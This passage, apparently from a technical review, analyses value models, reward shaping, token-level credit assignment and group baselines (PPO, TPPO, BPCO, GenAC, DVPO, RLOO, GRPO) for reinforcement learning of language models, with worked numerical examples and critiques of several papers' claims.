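TPPO raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6 per cent with PPO to 41.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Sign accuracy improved much less. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained value models of both designs with the same loss, TPPO's design got the direction of change right 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for the ordinary design. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly.

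The gap was wider, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, when the policy and value model trained together. But about two thirds of the final gap arose because PPO's accuracy fell. TPPO's accuracy ended at about 52.7 per cent, still close to chance.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO got the sign of the advantage right 15.3 to 19.9 points more often at those checkpoints. This measure hardly tests TPPO's value model, although it seems to match the benchmark gains better. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, and TPPO's predictions are always between 0 and 1, so the advantage is positive for every correct response and negative for every wrong one, however bad the predictions are. The reference advantage, which uses an estimate of the true value, has the same sign unless that estimate equals the score. When they are equal, for example because the response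 and all 128 continuations are correct, the reference advantage is zero and counts as a disagreement.

PPO's policy seems to have produced more prefixes whose outcome was already settled. Their number isn't in the paper, but it does give the share of intervals over which the estimated value changed at all. The difference between the two methods in that share is almost the same as the reported gain:

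| Training step | Gain in advantage-sign accuracy (points) | Extra share of intervals with a change in value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect a difference between the two policies.

A better explanation for the benchmark results is that TPPO predicts the level of the value more accurately, even though it rarely identifies which step changed the value. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the main experiments, the accuracy of the level determines how noisy the advantages are. On AIME problems, TPPO's predictions were closer to the estimated true values at every point in the response. The network's typical outputs also suggest that its predictions change gradually. After the first position, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.002, while a fall in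 the predicted value from 0.9 to 0.1 requires a total change of −4.4. Unless a few outputs are extremely large, such a fall must take hundreds or thousands of tokens.

TPPO may also help by making training more stable, since its policy gradients were smaller and its policy stayed random for longer. An ordinary value model trained with TPPO's loss did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO, so the loss accounts for only part of the gain.

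TPPO's gain over PPO also depends on how well PPO performed. GRPO beat PPO in both main comparisons, and TPPO led GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPPO scored 19.9 per cent, GRPO 19.0 and PPO 16.3. In the coding experiments, TPPO beat PPO by 15.5 points on one benchmark, but PPO had lowered the original model's score by 4.3 points.

### Six changes to the standard recipe

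Qi and colleagues developed a recipe called Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) by starting from a common PPO program and changing one component at a time. They used the 1,460 problems mentioned earlier, which their model could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100 per cent on such a small dataset, so failure to do so suggests a problem with the training method. They used AIME 2025 problems to check for overfitting.

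| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit each token's change in probability instead of its ratio | Stable at $\lambda = 1$, unstable at 0.99 |
| Restrict predictions to the range of possible scores | Stable at $\lambda = 0.99$ |
| Train the value model on full returns | Steadier and faster learning |
| Stop normalizing advantages | Similar training reward, less overfitting |
| Show the value model the correct answer | Faster learning, but AIME scores peaked earlier |
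| Use length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$, without the answer | Faster than $\lambda = 1$, less overfitting than 0.99 |

An ordinary value model's output can be any number, even if every score is 0 or 1. If it predicts 1.2 before a token in a correct response, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is −0.2, so training makes a token from a correct answer less likely. BPCO prevents such predictions by passing the network's output $z$ through

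$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right),$$

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible scores. With scores of 0 and 1, an output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5 and an output of 10 gives 0.97.

Before the change to full returns, Qi and colleagues' explained variance was misleadingly high because, with $\lambda = 0.99$, the targets were mostly the value model's own predictions. If the value model predicts the same number $\hat V$ throughout a response with no penalties, the target $n$ tokens before the last one is

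$$\hat V + \lambda^{n}(R - \hat V).$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the actual score has a weight of only 0.007 in the value model's target at $n = 500$ tokens from the end of a response. Suppose the value model predicts 0.9 for half the responses, which all score 0, and 0.1 for the other half, which all score 1. Its targets at that point are about 0.89 and 0.11. Its explained variance is over 0.99 against these targets but −2.2 against the full returns.

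Qi and colleagues' version of the measure also ignores constant errors, because it uses the variance of the errors instead of their average square. A value model whose predictions were all 0.3 too high could still have an explained variance of 1. The version in *VinePPO* would count this error.

Qi and colleagues next tested BPCO on about 40,000 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared it with a strong PPO-style baseline that already used full-return targets and length-adaptive $\lambda$. BPCO differed only in bounding the value model's predictions and leaving the advantages unnormalized. It had higher explained variance against full returns throughout training and better AIME scores. They also removed each change separately from a version of BPCO that showed the value model the correct answers, and found that bounding the predictions clearly helped, while leaving the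 advantages unnormalized helped only modestly.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the baseline stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps, while BPCO kept improving. These results are good evidence that BPCO predicts returns better and trains more stably. Qi and colleagues did not test whether BPCO is better at ranking next steps or tracking changes.

### Letting the value model reason in text

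An ordinary value model makes each prediction in one pass through the network, with a fixed amount of computation. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this isn't enough to predict some values. Judging half a proof, for instance, may require several steps of reasoning. They cite theoretical work showing that a network of fixed depth probably can't compute some value functions in one pass, but could if it wrote out intermediate steps. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs in real responses.

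The GenAC paper compares value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the returns of a frozen policy. Larger ordinary value models were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied considerably between random seeds. GenAC, the paper's alternative, writes an analysis of the partial response and then gives the probability of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. It was more accurate than the ordinary models at every size, and its accuracy improved as it got larger.

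GenAC's prompt also includes the policy's size and average success rate, which made the predictions more accurate. With this information but no further training, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129. GenAC's 8-billion-parameter value model reached 0.051 after training on the policy's results. A strong general model may judge a piece of reasoning well without being able to predict how often a particular weaker model will finish it correctly.

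Shan and colleagues also repeated the ranking test with different numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Random choice (%) | Ordinary value model (%) | GenAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

Here the ordinary value model, trained to convergence on a fixed policy, did better than chance. The one in *VinePPO* did no better than chance for most of its training, but it had the harder task of following a policy that changed after every batch. The two studies also used different models and divided responses into steps differently.

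GenAC's lead over the ordinary value model also grew on problems unlike those in its training data. Its squared error was 20 per cent lower than the ordinary model's on familiar problems, and about 50 per cent lower on the 2024 AIME and on graduate-level science questions. This could help during training, as the policy begins to write responses unlike those it started with.

GenAC's policy averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for Yuan and colleagues' method and 50.2 for GRPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as one of PPO's. GenAC improved rankings by 10 points or more and benchmark scores by 1.5 points, while TPPO improved sign accuracy by about two points and benchmark scores by 7 or 8. The studies are too different to compare directly, but these figures give reason to doubt that a single accuracy measure can predict policy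 gains.

### Showing the value model the answer

Giving the value model more information usually takes less compute than having it reason in text. The experiments in *Le Critique* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. They used $\lambda = 1$ and hidden information that meets the no-bias condition, so the information could help the policy only by making its updates less noisy.

On puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the value model received the correct answer, and on Sudoku it received the completed grid. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, the value model received the three other responses to the same prompt and their scores. In all these tasks, the policy earned more reward during training with these value models than with an ordinary value model or a group average. On CodeIO, the ordinary value model did slightly worse than the group average. The CodeIO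 result is especially useful because the value model that read the other responses needed no answer key.

The largest gain was on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell at a time. A number can look reasonable and still make the puzzle impossible to solve. Without the completed grid, the value model would almost have to solve the puzzle to know whether a move was right. The reported gains are in reward on the training tasks, averaged over two or three runs, and don't measure performance on new kinds of problem.

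Qi and colleagues found that, on their small dataset, giving the value model the answers made the policy learn faster but also overfit sooner. On the larger dataset, it improved AIME scores as well. Official solutions helped modestly, although they were available for only 7,300 of the 40,300 problems.

### Updating the policy without a final score

In most of these experiments the policy still learned from the response's final score. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, use the value model's predictions instead wherever they seem accurate enough. Their method cuts an earlier response at a random point and has the policy write several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. The value model then predicts the final score from the end of each one. A continuation's advantage is its own prediction minus the average prediction for the group:

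$$\hat A_i = \hat V_i - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g}\hat V_j,$$

where $g$ is the number of continuations. Subtracting the average removes any error that all the predictions share, but not errors that differ between continuations. This is the same limitation that biases GAE when $\lambda$ is low.

The average is also the value model's training target for the prefix where the continuations began. Averaging makes this target less noisy, but it still consists of the value model's own predictions. To keep some real scores in the data, the program normally has the policy finish its responses on a quarter of the problems where it treats the value model as reliable.

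The program uses the value model on a problem only if the model's recent errors have been small, both overall and on that problem, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. It measures error by comparing the value predicted at a prefix with the average final score of the continuations from that prefix. This tests how close the predictions are to the average scores, but the policy update depends on how the predictions rank the continuations. A value model could therefore pass the test and still score a worse continuation above a better one.

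Long continuations probably make the value model's errors less harmful. After 10,000 tokens, two attempts at a proof may have very different chances of success, so a moderate prediction error is less likely to reverse their order. Progress stopped earlier when Wen and colleagues shortened the continuations to 2,000 tokens, and also when they used the value model on every problem without checking its accuracy.

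A 4-billion-parameter model trained on olympiad proofs reached a best score of 20.6 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for GRPO. It passed GRPO's best score after 90 steps instead of 120 and used 2.5 times less computation to generate text, partly because not every response had to be finished.

### Learned preference rewards

Almost all these measurements come from mathematics, programming or puzzles with verifiable rewards. The same tests would work with a learned reward model. A researcher would sample continuations from a prefix, score each with the frozen reward model, subtract any penalties that count towards the return, and take the average. This average would be the true value for training purposes, even if people disagreed with the reward model's scores.

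Explained variance would be harder to interpret. A value model could explain much of the variation between prompts by learning the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for each prompt, and still be unable to compare two continuations of the same prefix. Measuring explained variance separately for each prompt, alongside a ranking test, would be better.

Qi and colleagues' closest evidence on preference scores comes from open-ended prompts, where a language model graded each response against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster than both the PPO-style baseline and a group baseline, although the group baseline eventually caught up. Showing the rubric to the value model raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. Rubric grades resemble preference scores more closely than checks on numerical answers do, but they have a known range and explicit criteria.

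Nikulkov's test of half-finished responses used reward models trained on preferences. But it compared different responses from a fixed dataset, so it didn't measure how well the models ranked alternative next steps for the policy being trained.

Some of the fixes would also need changes. TPPO's formula assumes that a response either succeeds or fails, and BPCO needs a minimum and maximum score, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have. Open-ended requests seldom have a single correct answer to give the value model, but its input could still include other responses to the same prompt and their scores. VinePPO's sampling works with any score and would take the least compute on short chat responses, though the reward model would also have to score every continuation.

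The main reason to expect similar weaknesses with learned reward models and right-or-wrong checks is that, in both cases, the value model usually gets only one final score for each long prefix. A learned reward model gives more finely graded scores, which could be easier to learn from or could add their own noise.

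## Giving rewards to parts of a response

Several methods give each response more than one score by scoring its steps, sentences or tokens. Papers usually call these scores rewards, but some are values, and using a value as a reward trains the policy towards the wrong goal.

### Credit granted and credit predicted

A reward for a step counts towards the return, so adding one can change which responses are best under the training objective. The value of a prefix only predicts later rewards, so a more accurate prediction can make training more efficient but doesn't change which responses are best.

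Rewarding each step of a proof with the value of the prefix so far can teach the policy to pad its proofs. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the policy would succeed 90 per cent of the time from any point in a certain proof, so every prefix has a value of 0.9. A ten-step version would receive a total reward of 9, while an equally good three-step version would receive 2.7. Rewarding the change in value at each step would avoid this, because every change in this example is zero and extra steps would add no reward.

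The distinction matters most for process reward models, which give a number to each step of a response, where an ordinary reward model scores only the whole. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, describe two sources of training labels for them. OpenAI paid people to judge individual steps of mathematical solutions. A later system, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from a step and uses the share that reach the right answer as the step's label. That share estimates the value of the prefix that ends with the step, so a model trained on it is a value model for whichever policy wrote the continuations. The two kinds of label can disagree:

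| Step | Person's judgement | Success rate of continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A correct start to a proof that the policy can't finish | Good | Near 0 |
| "To undo a 20% discount, add", when the policy corrects itself nine times in ten | Bad | 0.9 |
| A correct restatement of an easy problem | Good | High, but no higher than before the step |

The success rates also go out of date as the policy improves, while a person's judgement of a step does not. Turning success rates into credit for a step requires subtracting the rate before the step from the rate after it, as VinePPO does. Human judgements can be used directly as rewards, but they change the objective. If every correct step gets a point, the policy can increase its reward by writing more correct steps, even if they aren't useful.

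### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards along the way without changing which policies are optimal. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, their method restricts the extra reward to a difference between two potentials. A potential, $\Phi$, is any function of the prefix. Without discounting, the new reward is

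$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \Phi(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

Adding up these rewards from step $t$ to the end cancels every potential except the first:

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

The return from $s_t$ is lower by $\Phi(s_t)$ whichever token the policy chooses next. The value of the prefix is lower by the same amount, so the exact advantage is unchanged:

$$A'_t = \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big) - \big(V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = A_t.$$

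The extra rewards would have no effect if the advantages were exact, so they can help only when the value estimates are imperfect. In the extreme case where the potential equals the true value, each token's new reward is its advantage and every prefix's new value is zero, so a value model that always predicts zero is perfect. In the shirt problem, the reward at "add" would be −1.2 and the reward at every later token would be 0, so the value model would not have to detect the mistake.

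*Effective Reward Specification* also describes a 2003 result that this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at the potential. Shaping therefore helps in much the same way as a well-initialized value model, but someone has to supply the potential. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that the 1999 theorem gives no practical method for finding a useful potential.

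A process reward model trained on success rates is a natural candidate for the potential. The program would credit each step with the change in predicted success and set the potential to zero after the last token. At $\lambda = 1$ with fresh samples, prediction errors would then act as errors in a baseline and cancel on average.

### Dividing the final score among tokens

Other methods start from an ordinary reward model and divide its one score among the tokens. An early example is attention-based credit, which Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, combines information from different tokens using numbers called attention weights. Chan and colleagues take the weights that the reward model's last layer uses when it produces the score, average them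 over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescale them to sum to one over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight for token $t$, the token receives

$$m\,\alpha_t R,$$

and the last token also receives $(1-m)R$. The mixing weight $m$ is between 0 and 1. The calculation costs almost nothing, because the reward model computes the attention weights anyway.

The rewards always add up to $R$, so the ranking of complete responses stays the same. The policy gradient can still change, because PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward. Dropping earlier rewards is normally harmless, since a token can't affect rewards that were fixed before it. But attention weights are computed from the finished response, so a later token can change an earlier token's share of $R$, and PPO leaves that effect out of the later token's credit.

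Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is always the same, and the second is X or Y with equal probability. Let $m = 1$, and suppose the reward model attends mostly to the first token after reading X and mostly to the second after reading Y.

| | Ends with X | Ends with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| First token's share | 90% | 10% |
| Reward at the first token | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Reward at the second token | 0.10 | 0.72 |

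X leads to the higher score, but the return from the second token is 0.10 for X and 0.72 for Y. Even with a perfect value model, the advantage would be −0.31 for X and +0.31 for Y, so training would make the better response less likely. Y still has the higher return when $m$ is 0.5, at 0.76 compared with 0.55 for X.

Equal shares don't solve the problem, because any share of the final score depends on what the policy writes later. Suppose the policy can stop at token 100 or write 100 more tokens, and the response scores 1 either way. If it stops, the return from token 100 is 0.01. If it continues, tokens 100 to 200 get 101 of the 200 equal shares, so the return is 0.505. The policy would learn to write more when scores are positive and to stop when they are negative.

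A program could include the shares given to earlier tokens in each token's return, but at $\lambda = 1$ every token would then be credited with the whole score, so dividing the score would change nothing. When $\lambda$ is lower, dividing the score also brings part of it closer to the early tokens, so their advantages depend less on the value model. This may partly explain the faster and more stable training that Chan and colleagues report in three settings, including dialogue.

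The paper's proof that the method is a case of potential-based shaping doesn't hold. The proposed potential is the final score multiplied by the attention weight accumulated so far. It isn't a function of the prefix, because two completions of the same prefix would give that prefix different potentials. It also ends at $R$ instead of zero. The paper correctly states that the best policy is unchanged if training maximizes the total reward, but this follows from preserving the total and doesn't show that PPO's updates lead to that policy.

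*SCAR* (2025) criticizes attention weights for a different reason, calling them a "heuristic proxy" for importance. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for crediting each piece of text with its average marginal contribution to the score. These credits are still shares of a finished response's score, so the method, though more principled, has the same problem with dropped shares.

### Sentences first, then tokens

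Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy score too finely can make training less stable. Their method, which is for learned reward models, divides the score among sentences before working with tokens, because people judge claims and sentences.

To estimate how much a sentence matters, the program deletes one word from it, scores the altered response and records the change in score. It tries up to three such deletions per sentence and relates the score changes to changes in the sentence's internal representation. A formula from bargaining theory converts the estimates into shares of the reward and discourages near-zero shares. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

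The main text describes the results as token rewards that add up to the original score. The implementation in the appendix does something else. It calculates one advantage $A$ for the whole response and multiplies it at each token by a number that depends on the token's share $w_t$:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-m) + m\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar w$ is the average share and the clip function limits extreme ratios. No return drops any earlier shares, so the implementation avoids that source of bias. But Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for stability analyses returns that do drop them, and it doesn't describe the algorithm they ran. One of its claims is that advantages within a response stop moving together. In the implementation, they all have the same sign, because the multipliers can't be negative. In the shirt problem, the true statement that twenty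 per cent of $40 is $8 would still become less likely, only by a different amount from the mistake.

The multipliers can also bias the gradient. The error from an inaccurate baseline normally cancels on average, but it may not here, because the multipliers depend on the chosen token and on later text. Suppose two possible tokens lead to scores of 1 and 0.8, with multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5. With a baseline of 0.9, the weighted advantages are 0.05 and −0.15, which favour the better token. With a baseline of 0, they are 0.5 and 1.2, which favour the worse one.

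It is also unclear what the small network learns. It trains on the policy's own loss, which contains no measure of a token's effect on the score. In the form Chen and colleagues give, the loss for a response with a positive advantage is lowest when the weight goes to tokens the policy already found probable. The network still seems to help somewhat, since replacing it with equal shares within each sentence lowered the win rate against ordinary RLHF from 53.3 to 48.5 per cent.

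In further comparisons, Chen and colleagues trained two smaller policies, each with a different reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses:

| Opponent | Gemma-2-2B: wins and losses (%) | Qwen3-4B: wins and losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58.1 and 28.4 | 56.8 and 29.8 |
| Attention-based credit | 50.9 and 31.8 | 50.9 and 31.5 |
| SCAR | 45.6 and 35.3 | 46.3 and 35.6 |

The results for the main policy, Gemma-2-9B, were more mixed. With a larger reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on all five datasets, attention-based credit on three and SCAR on four, but some of these wins were by less than a point. Each training step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF, compared with 11.7 for ordinary RLHF, 13.2 for attention-based credit and 27.0 for SCAR.

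The evidence on stability is weaker than the evidence on preferences. Early in training, the average change in PPO's objective between measurements was 0.001 for S2T-RLHF and 0.011 for ordinary RLHF, but the reported standard deviations were 0.013 and 0.034. In one run with a high learning rate, attention-based credit and SCAR drove the training reward below zero for a long period while the policy kept moving away from the reference model. This did not happen with S2T-RLHF. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to dividing the reward finely, which amplifies noise. Bias from dropped shares could produce the same pattern, and a run that kept all the shares in the return would help distinguish the two explanations.

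### Attributing a step's reward to its tokens

Wu and colleagues begin with a process reward model's number for each step, $R_s$, and ask which tokens in the step influenced it. They define a token's influence as the change in $R_s$ when a meaningless token takes its place. Replacing every token in turn would require a separate pass through the model for each one. Their method, P2T, estimates all the influences from a single forward and backward pass:

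$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the process reward model and $e_\varnothing$ is the list for the meaningless token. This is a straight-line approximation, so it can be inaccurate when the replacement changes the input a lot. The token then receives

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\,R_s,$$

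with $\eta = 0.5$, and the program adds $R_i$ to the advantage that GRPO calculated from a check on the final answer.

This doesn't preserve the step's total reward, although Wu and colleagues describe it as redistribution. In a step of 100 tokens with a reward of 1, each token gets 1 plus a share of another 0.5, for a total of 100.5. If these numbers were included in the return as ordinary rewards, longer correct steps would receive more reward. Adding them directly to the advantage avoids this incentive to write longer steps, because each number affects only the probability of its own token.

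It also means a token gets no process reward for later steps. This is harmless if the process reward model predicts success from the end of the step, since that prediction already accounts for what is likely to follow. If the model scores only whether the step is correct, as Wu and colleagues describe theirs, a correct step that leads to a dead end gets the full process reward, and only GRPO's part of the advantage can penalize it.

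The method also uses the size of the influence and ignores its sign, which is odd because, in a correct step, a token that lowered the model's assessment gets as large a bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. Wu and colleagues tried a version that used the sign, and it did worse. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training signal | Average score (%) |
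|---|---|
| Check on the final answer | 48.0 |
| Plus the same process reward for every token in a step | 50.6 |
| Plus P2T, using the sign of the influence | 52.6 |
| Plus P2T, using only its size | 53.8 |

In Wu and colleagues' tests, P2T improved on GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of that gain comes from a second reward model that GRPO alone didn't have, and the second row of the table isolates this part. The remaining 3.2 points are hard to explain. In a 100-token step, the bonus adds only half a per cent to the total, so it can matter only if a few tokens receive most of it. Yet varying $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 moved the average by at most 0.6 points.

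The choice of process reward model and of meaningless token mattered more. Two other process reward models gave averages of 52.4 and 50.0. Using the token that marks the end of a conversation turn as the meaningless token gave an average of 50.3, slightly below the average from giving every token in a step the same reward.

### Training the value model in advance

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) removes the reward model from reinforcement learning and keeps only a value model. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the value model on the data that would otherwise train a reward model. They then freeze it and use its output at each token as the advantage in PPO's clipped objective.

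The model's output estimates $Q(s_t, a_t)$, and the program doesn't subtract the value of the prefix. With fresh samples, leaving out that baseline adds noise but no bias. In the shirt problem, an accurate model would give −1 to "add" and to every harmless token after it, so the credit varies between tokens but doesn't single out the mistake. The true advantages would be −1.2 for "add" and 0 for each of those later tokens.

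Huang and colleagues justify freezing the pretrained model by arguing that reinforcement learning brings no new human feedback, so learning a value model from a fixed reward model would add no information beyond the preference data. But the policy's new responses do contain other information, because they show how the current policy tends to complete a partial response. The formal result avoids this problem by assuming that the pretrained model is already close to the true $Q$ of the policy being trained. The proof in *Lean and Mean* (2025), the first version of the paper, also requires the policy to stay within the range of the original data.

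They also argue that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on the policy. That is true of the score of a finished response, but not of the value of a prefix. In the earlier example, token A became better than token B once the policy usually wrote a good ending after A. A value model frozen at the start would still reward the ending itself, but it would keep pushing the policy away from A. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ would correct this even with a poor value model, because the ending's high score would raise A's advantage.

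Errors in a frozen value model therefore persist throughout training, as they do in a fixed reward model. The update includes no final score that could correct them, and any error that differs between possible next tokens changes what the policy learns. DVPO might reduce this problem because its value model can also take sample answers from a policy as input, which give some indication of how that policy behaves. However, Huang and colleagues call the trained model "policy-agnostic" and acknowledge that its guidance stays fixed and could fail if conditions change greatly.

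On a test set of scored responses, DVPO's frozen model, based on Llama 3 8B, ranked the better response higher 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for PPO's value model. The test favours DVPO because its model was trained on responses from the same dataset, while PPO's was trained to predict the current policy's returns. The test doesn't show which model is better at ranking that policy's next tokens.

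DVPO's policies scored at least as well as PPO's on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge grades responses to difficult user requests. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 and PPO scored 36.3. When both started from a version of the model trained only on examples, the scores were 11.8 and 11.7. In that second setting, *Lean and Mean* reports that DVPO used 60 GB of memory per processor instead of 79, and took 48 seconds per step instead of 70. It also converged in 810 steps instead of 1,250, so the whole run would take about 11 hours instead of 24.

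These were short runs on general requests, starting from models that could already answer them. Like Nikulkov's experiments with a frozen value model, they don't test long training on difficult reasoning. Comparing the frozen predictions with the results of sampled continuations at the beginning and end of a run would show how much less accurate the predictions had become.

Huang and colleagues suggest periodically refreshing the value model with newly collected preferences. New human judgements would help if the policy had begun to write kinds of response that the old data didn't cover. But to keep up with changes in how the policy finishes its responses, the value model would only need to train on a fixed reward model's scores for new responses, as PPO's value model already does.

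## Replacing the value model with comparisons between responses

Unlike DVPO, which keeps a value model and drops the reward model during reinforcement learning, RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or a rule scores them, and the algorithm compares each response's score with those of the others.

### Two baselines for four responses

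RLOO's baseline for a response is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. With $K$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, uses the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, $s$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}.$$

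A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the average but leaves out the division. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 1:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the other three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| RLOO advantage | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of all four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
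| Dr. GRPO advantage | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRPO advantage | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages are always $K/(K-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, which is 4/3 here. RLOO's baseline for a response uses only the other responses, which the policy sampled independently, so the earlier proof applies and the baseline adds no bias. In Dr. GRPO, a response's own score makes up a quarter of its baseline. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* shows that this shrinks the average gradient to three quarters of its true length but doesn't change its direction.

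### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

For a single prompt, the division multiplies every advantage by the same number. It matters because that number differs between prompts. Take two prompts with eight responses each:

| Correct responses | Advantages without the division | Advantages with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 and −0.125 | 2.65 and −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 |

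Without the division, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1.75 for the first prompt and 4 for the second, so the first has 44 per cent as much weight. With the division, the totals are 5.3 and 8, and the first has 66 per cent as much. A prompt with seven correct responses gains weight in the same way. GRPO therefore gives problems that the policy nearly always or hardly ever solves more weight than they would otherwise have. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes the division because of this bias, but Lambert points out that a hard problem with one correct attempt may be just the kind that the policy should learn from.

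With right-or-wrong scores and groups of at most 16, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies advantages by a factor between 2 and about 4. Scores from a learned reward model can be much closer together, so the factor has no such limit. If four summaries score 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00, their GRPO advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the best summary to the worst only 50.5 per cent of the time, yet the advantages of these two are larger in magnitude than those of the right and wrong answers above.

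*To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured this effect on Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging up a pole, where scores vary continuously. In episodes of 25 actions, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations was 22 times the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times later, and GRPO with division by the standard deviation performed worse than Dr. GRPO. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the ratio stayed near three and the division made almost no difference.

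*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also argues that GRPO's optimization bias may make incorrect responses progressively longer. Standard GRPO, like the PPO baseline that VAPO improved on, averages the loss within each response, so each token of a long response gets less weight. Training therefore discourages long incorrect responses less than short ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides every response's loss by the same fixed length, which gives all tokens equal weight.

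### One advantage for the whole response

Each score is a sample of the return from the prompt, so the group average estimates $V(s_1)$, the value of the prompt alone. It doesn't estimate the value of any later prefix, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, as it would from a value model that predicted the same number at every position. In the shirt problem, RLOO would penalize the mistake and the correct arithmetic after it equally.

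With fresh samples this doesn't bias RLOO. Averaged over the ways a response might continue, the weight on token $a_t$ is $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_1)$. That differs from the true advantage by $V(s_t) - V(s_1)$, which is the same for every possible next token and so cancels. What remains is noise, and a larger group removes only a little of it. According to *Le Critique*, when the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the leave-one-out average has a variance of

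$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K-1}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, going from 8 responses to 16 lowers the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13. If the batch size stays the same, it also halves the number of different problems in the batch. Even an exact average might not help after the first token. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but has reached a prefix from which it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The average squared advantage from there is 0.25 with the prompt's value of 0.5 as the baseline, but would be 0.09 with the prefix's own value of 0.9.

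The policy also learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, because every advantage is then zero. If the policy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, the scores are all equal in about two thirds of groups of four and a fifth of groups of 16.

### The score still needs a source

GRPO never uses a value model, but it can do without a learned reward model only when a rule supplies the score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes only that case when it says GRPO "does not require an estimated reward model". Lambert notes that any of these algorithms can use either a learned reward model or a verifiable reward. *Aligning to What?* (2025), for example, trains with RLOO on scores from a learned reward model, minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

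Preference training determines a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant. A value model has to learn that constant for every prompt, whereas a group baseline removes it exactly. With two responses, for example, each is the other's baseline, so the constant cancels in the advantages $R_1 - R_2$ and $R_2 - R_1$.

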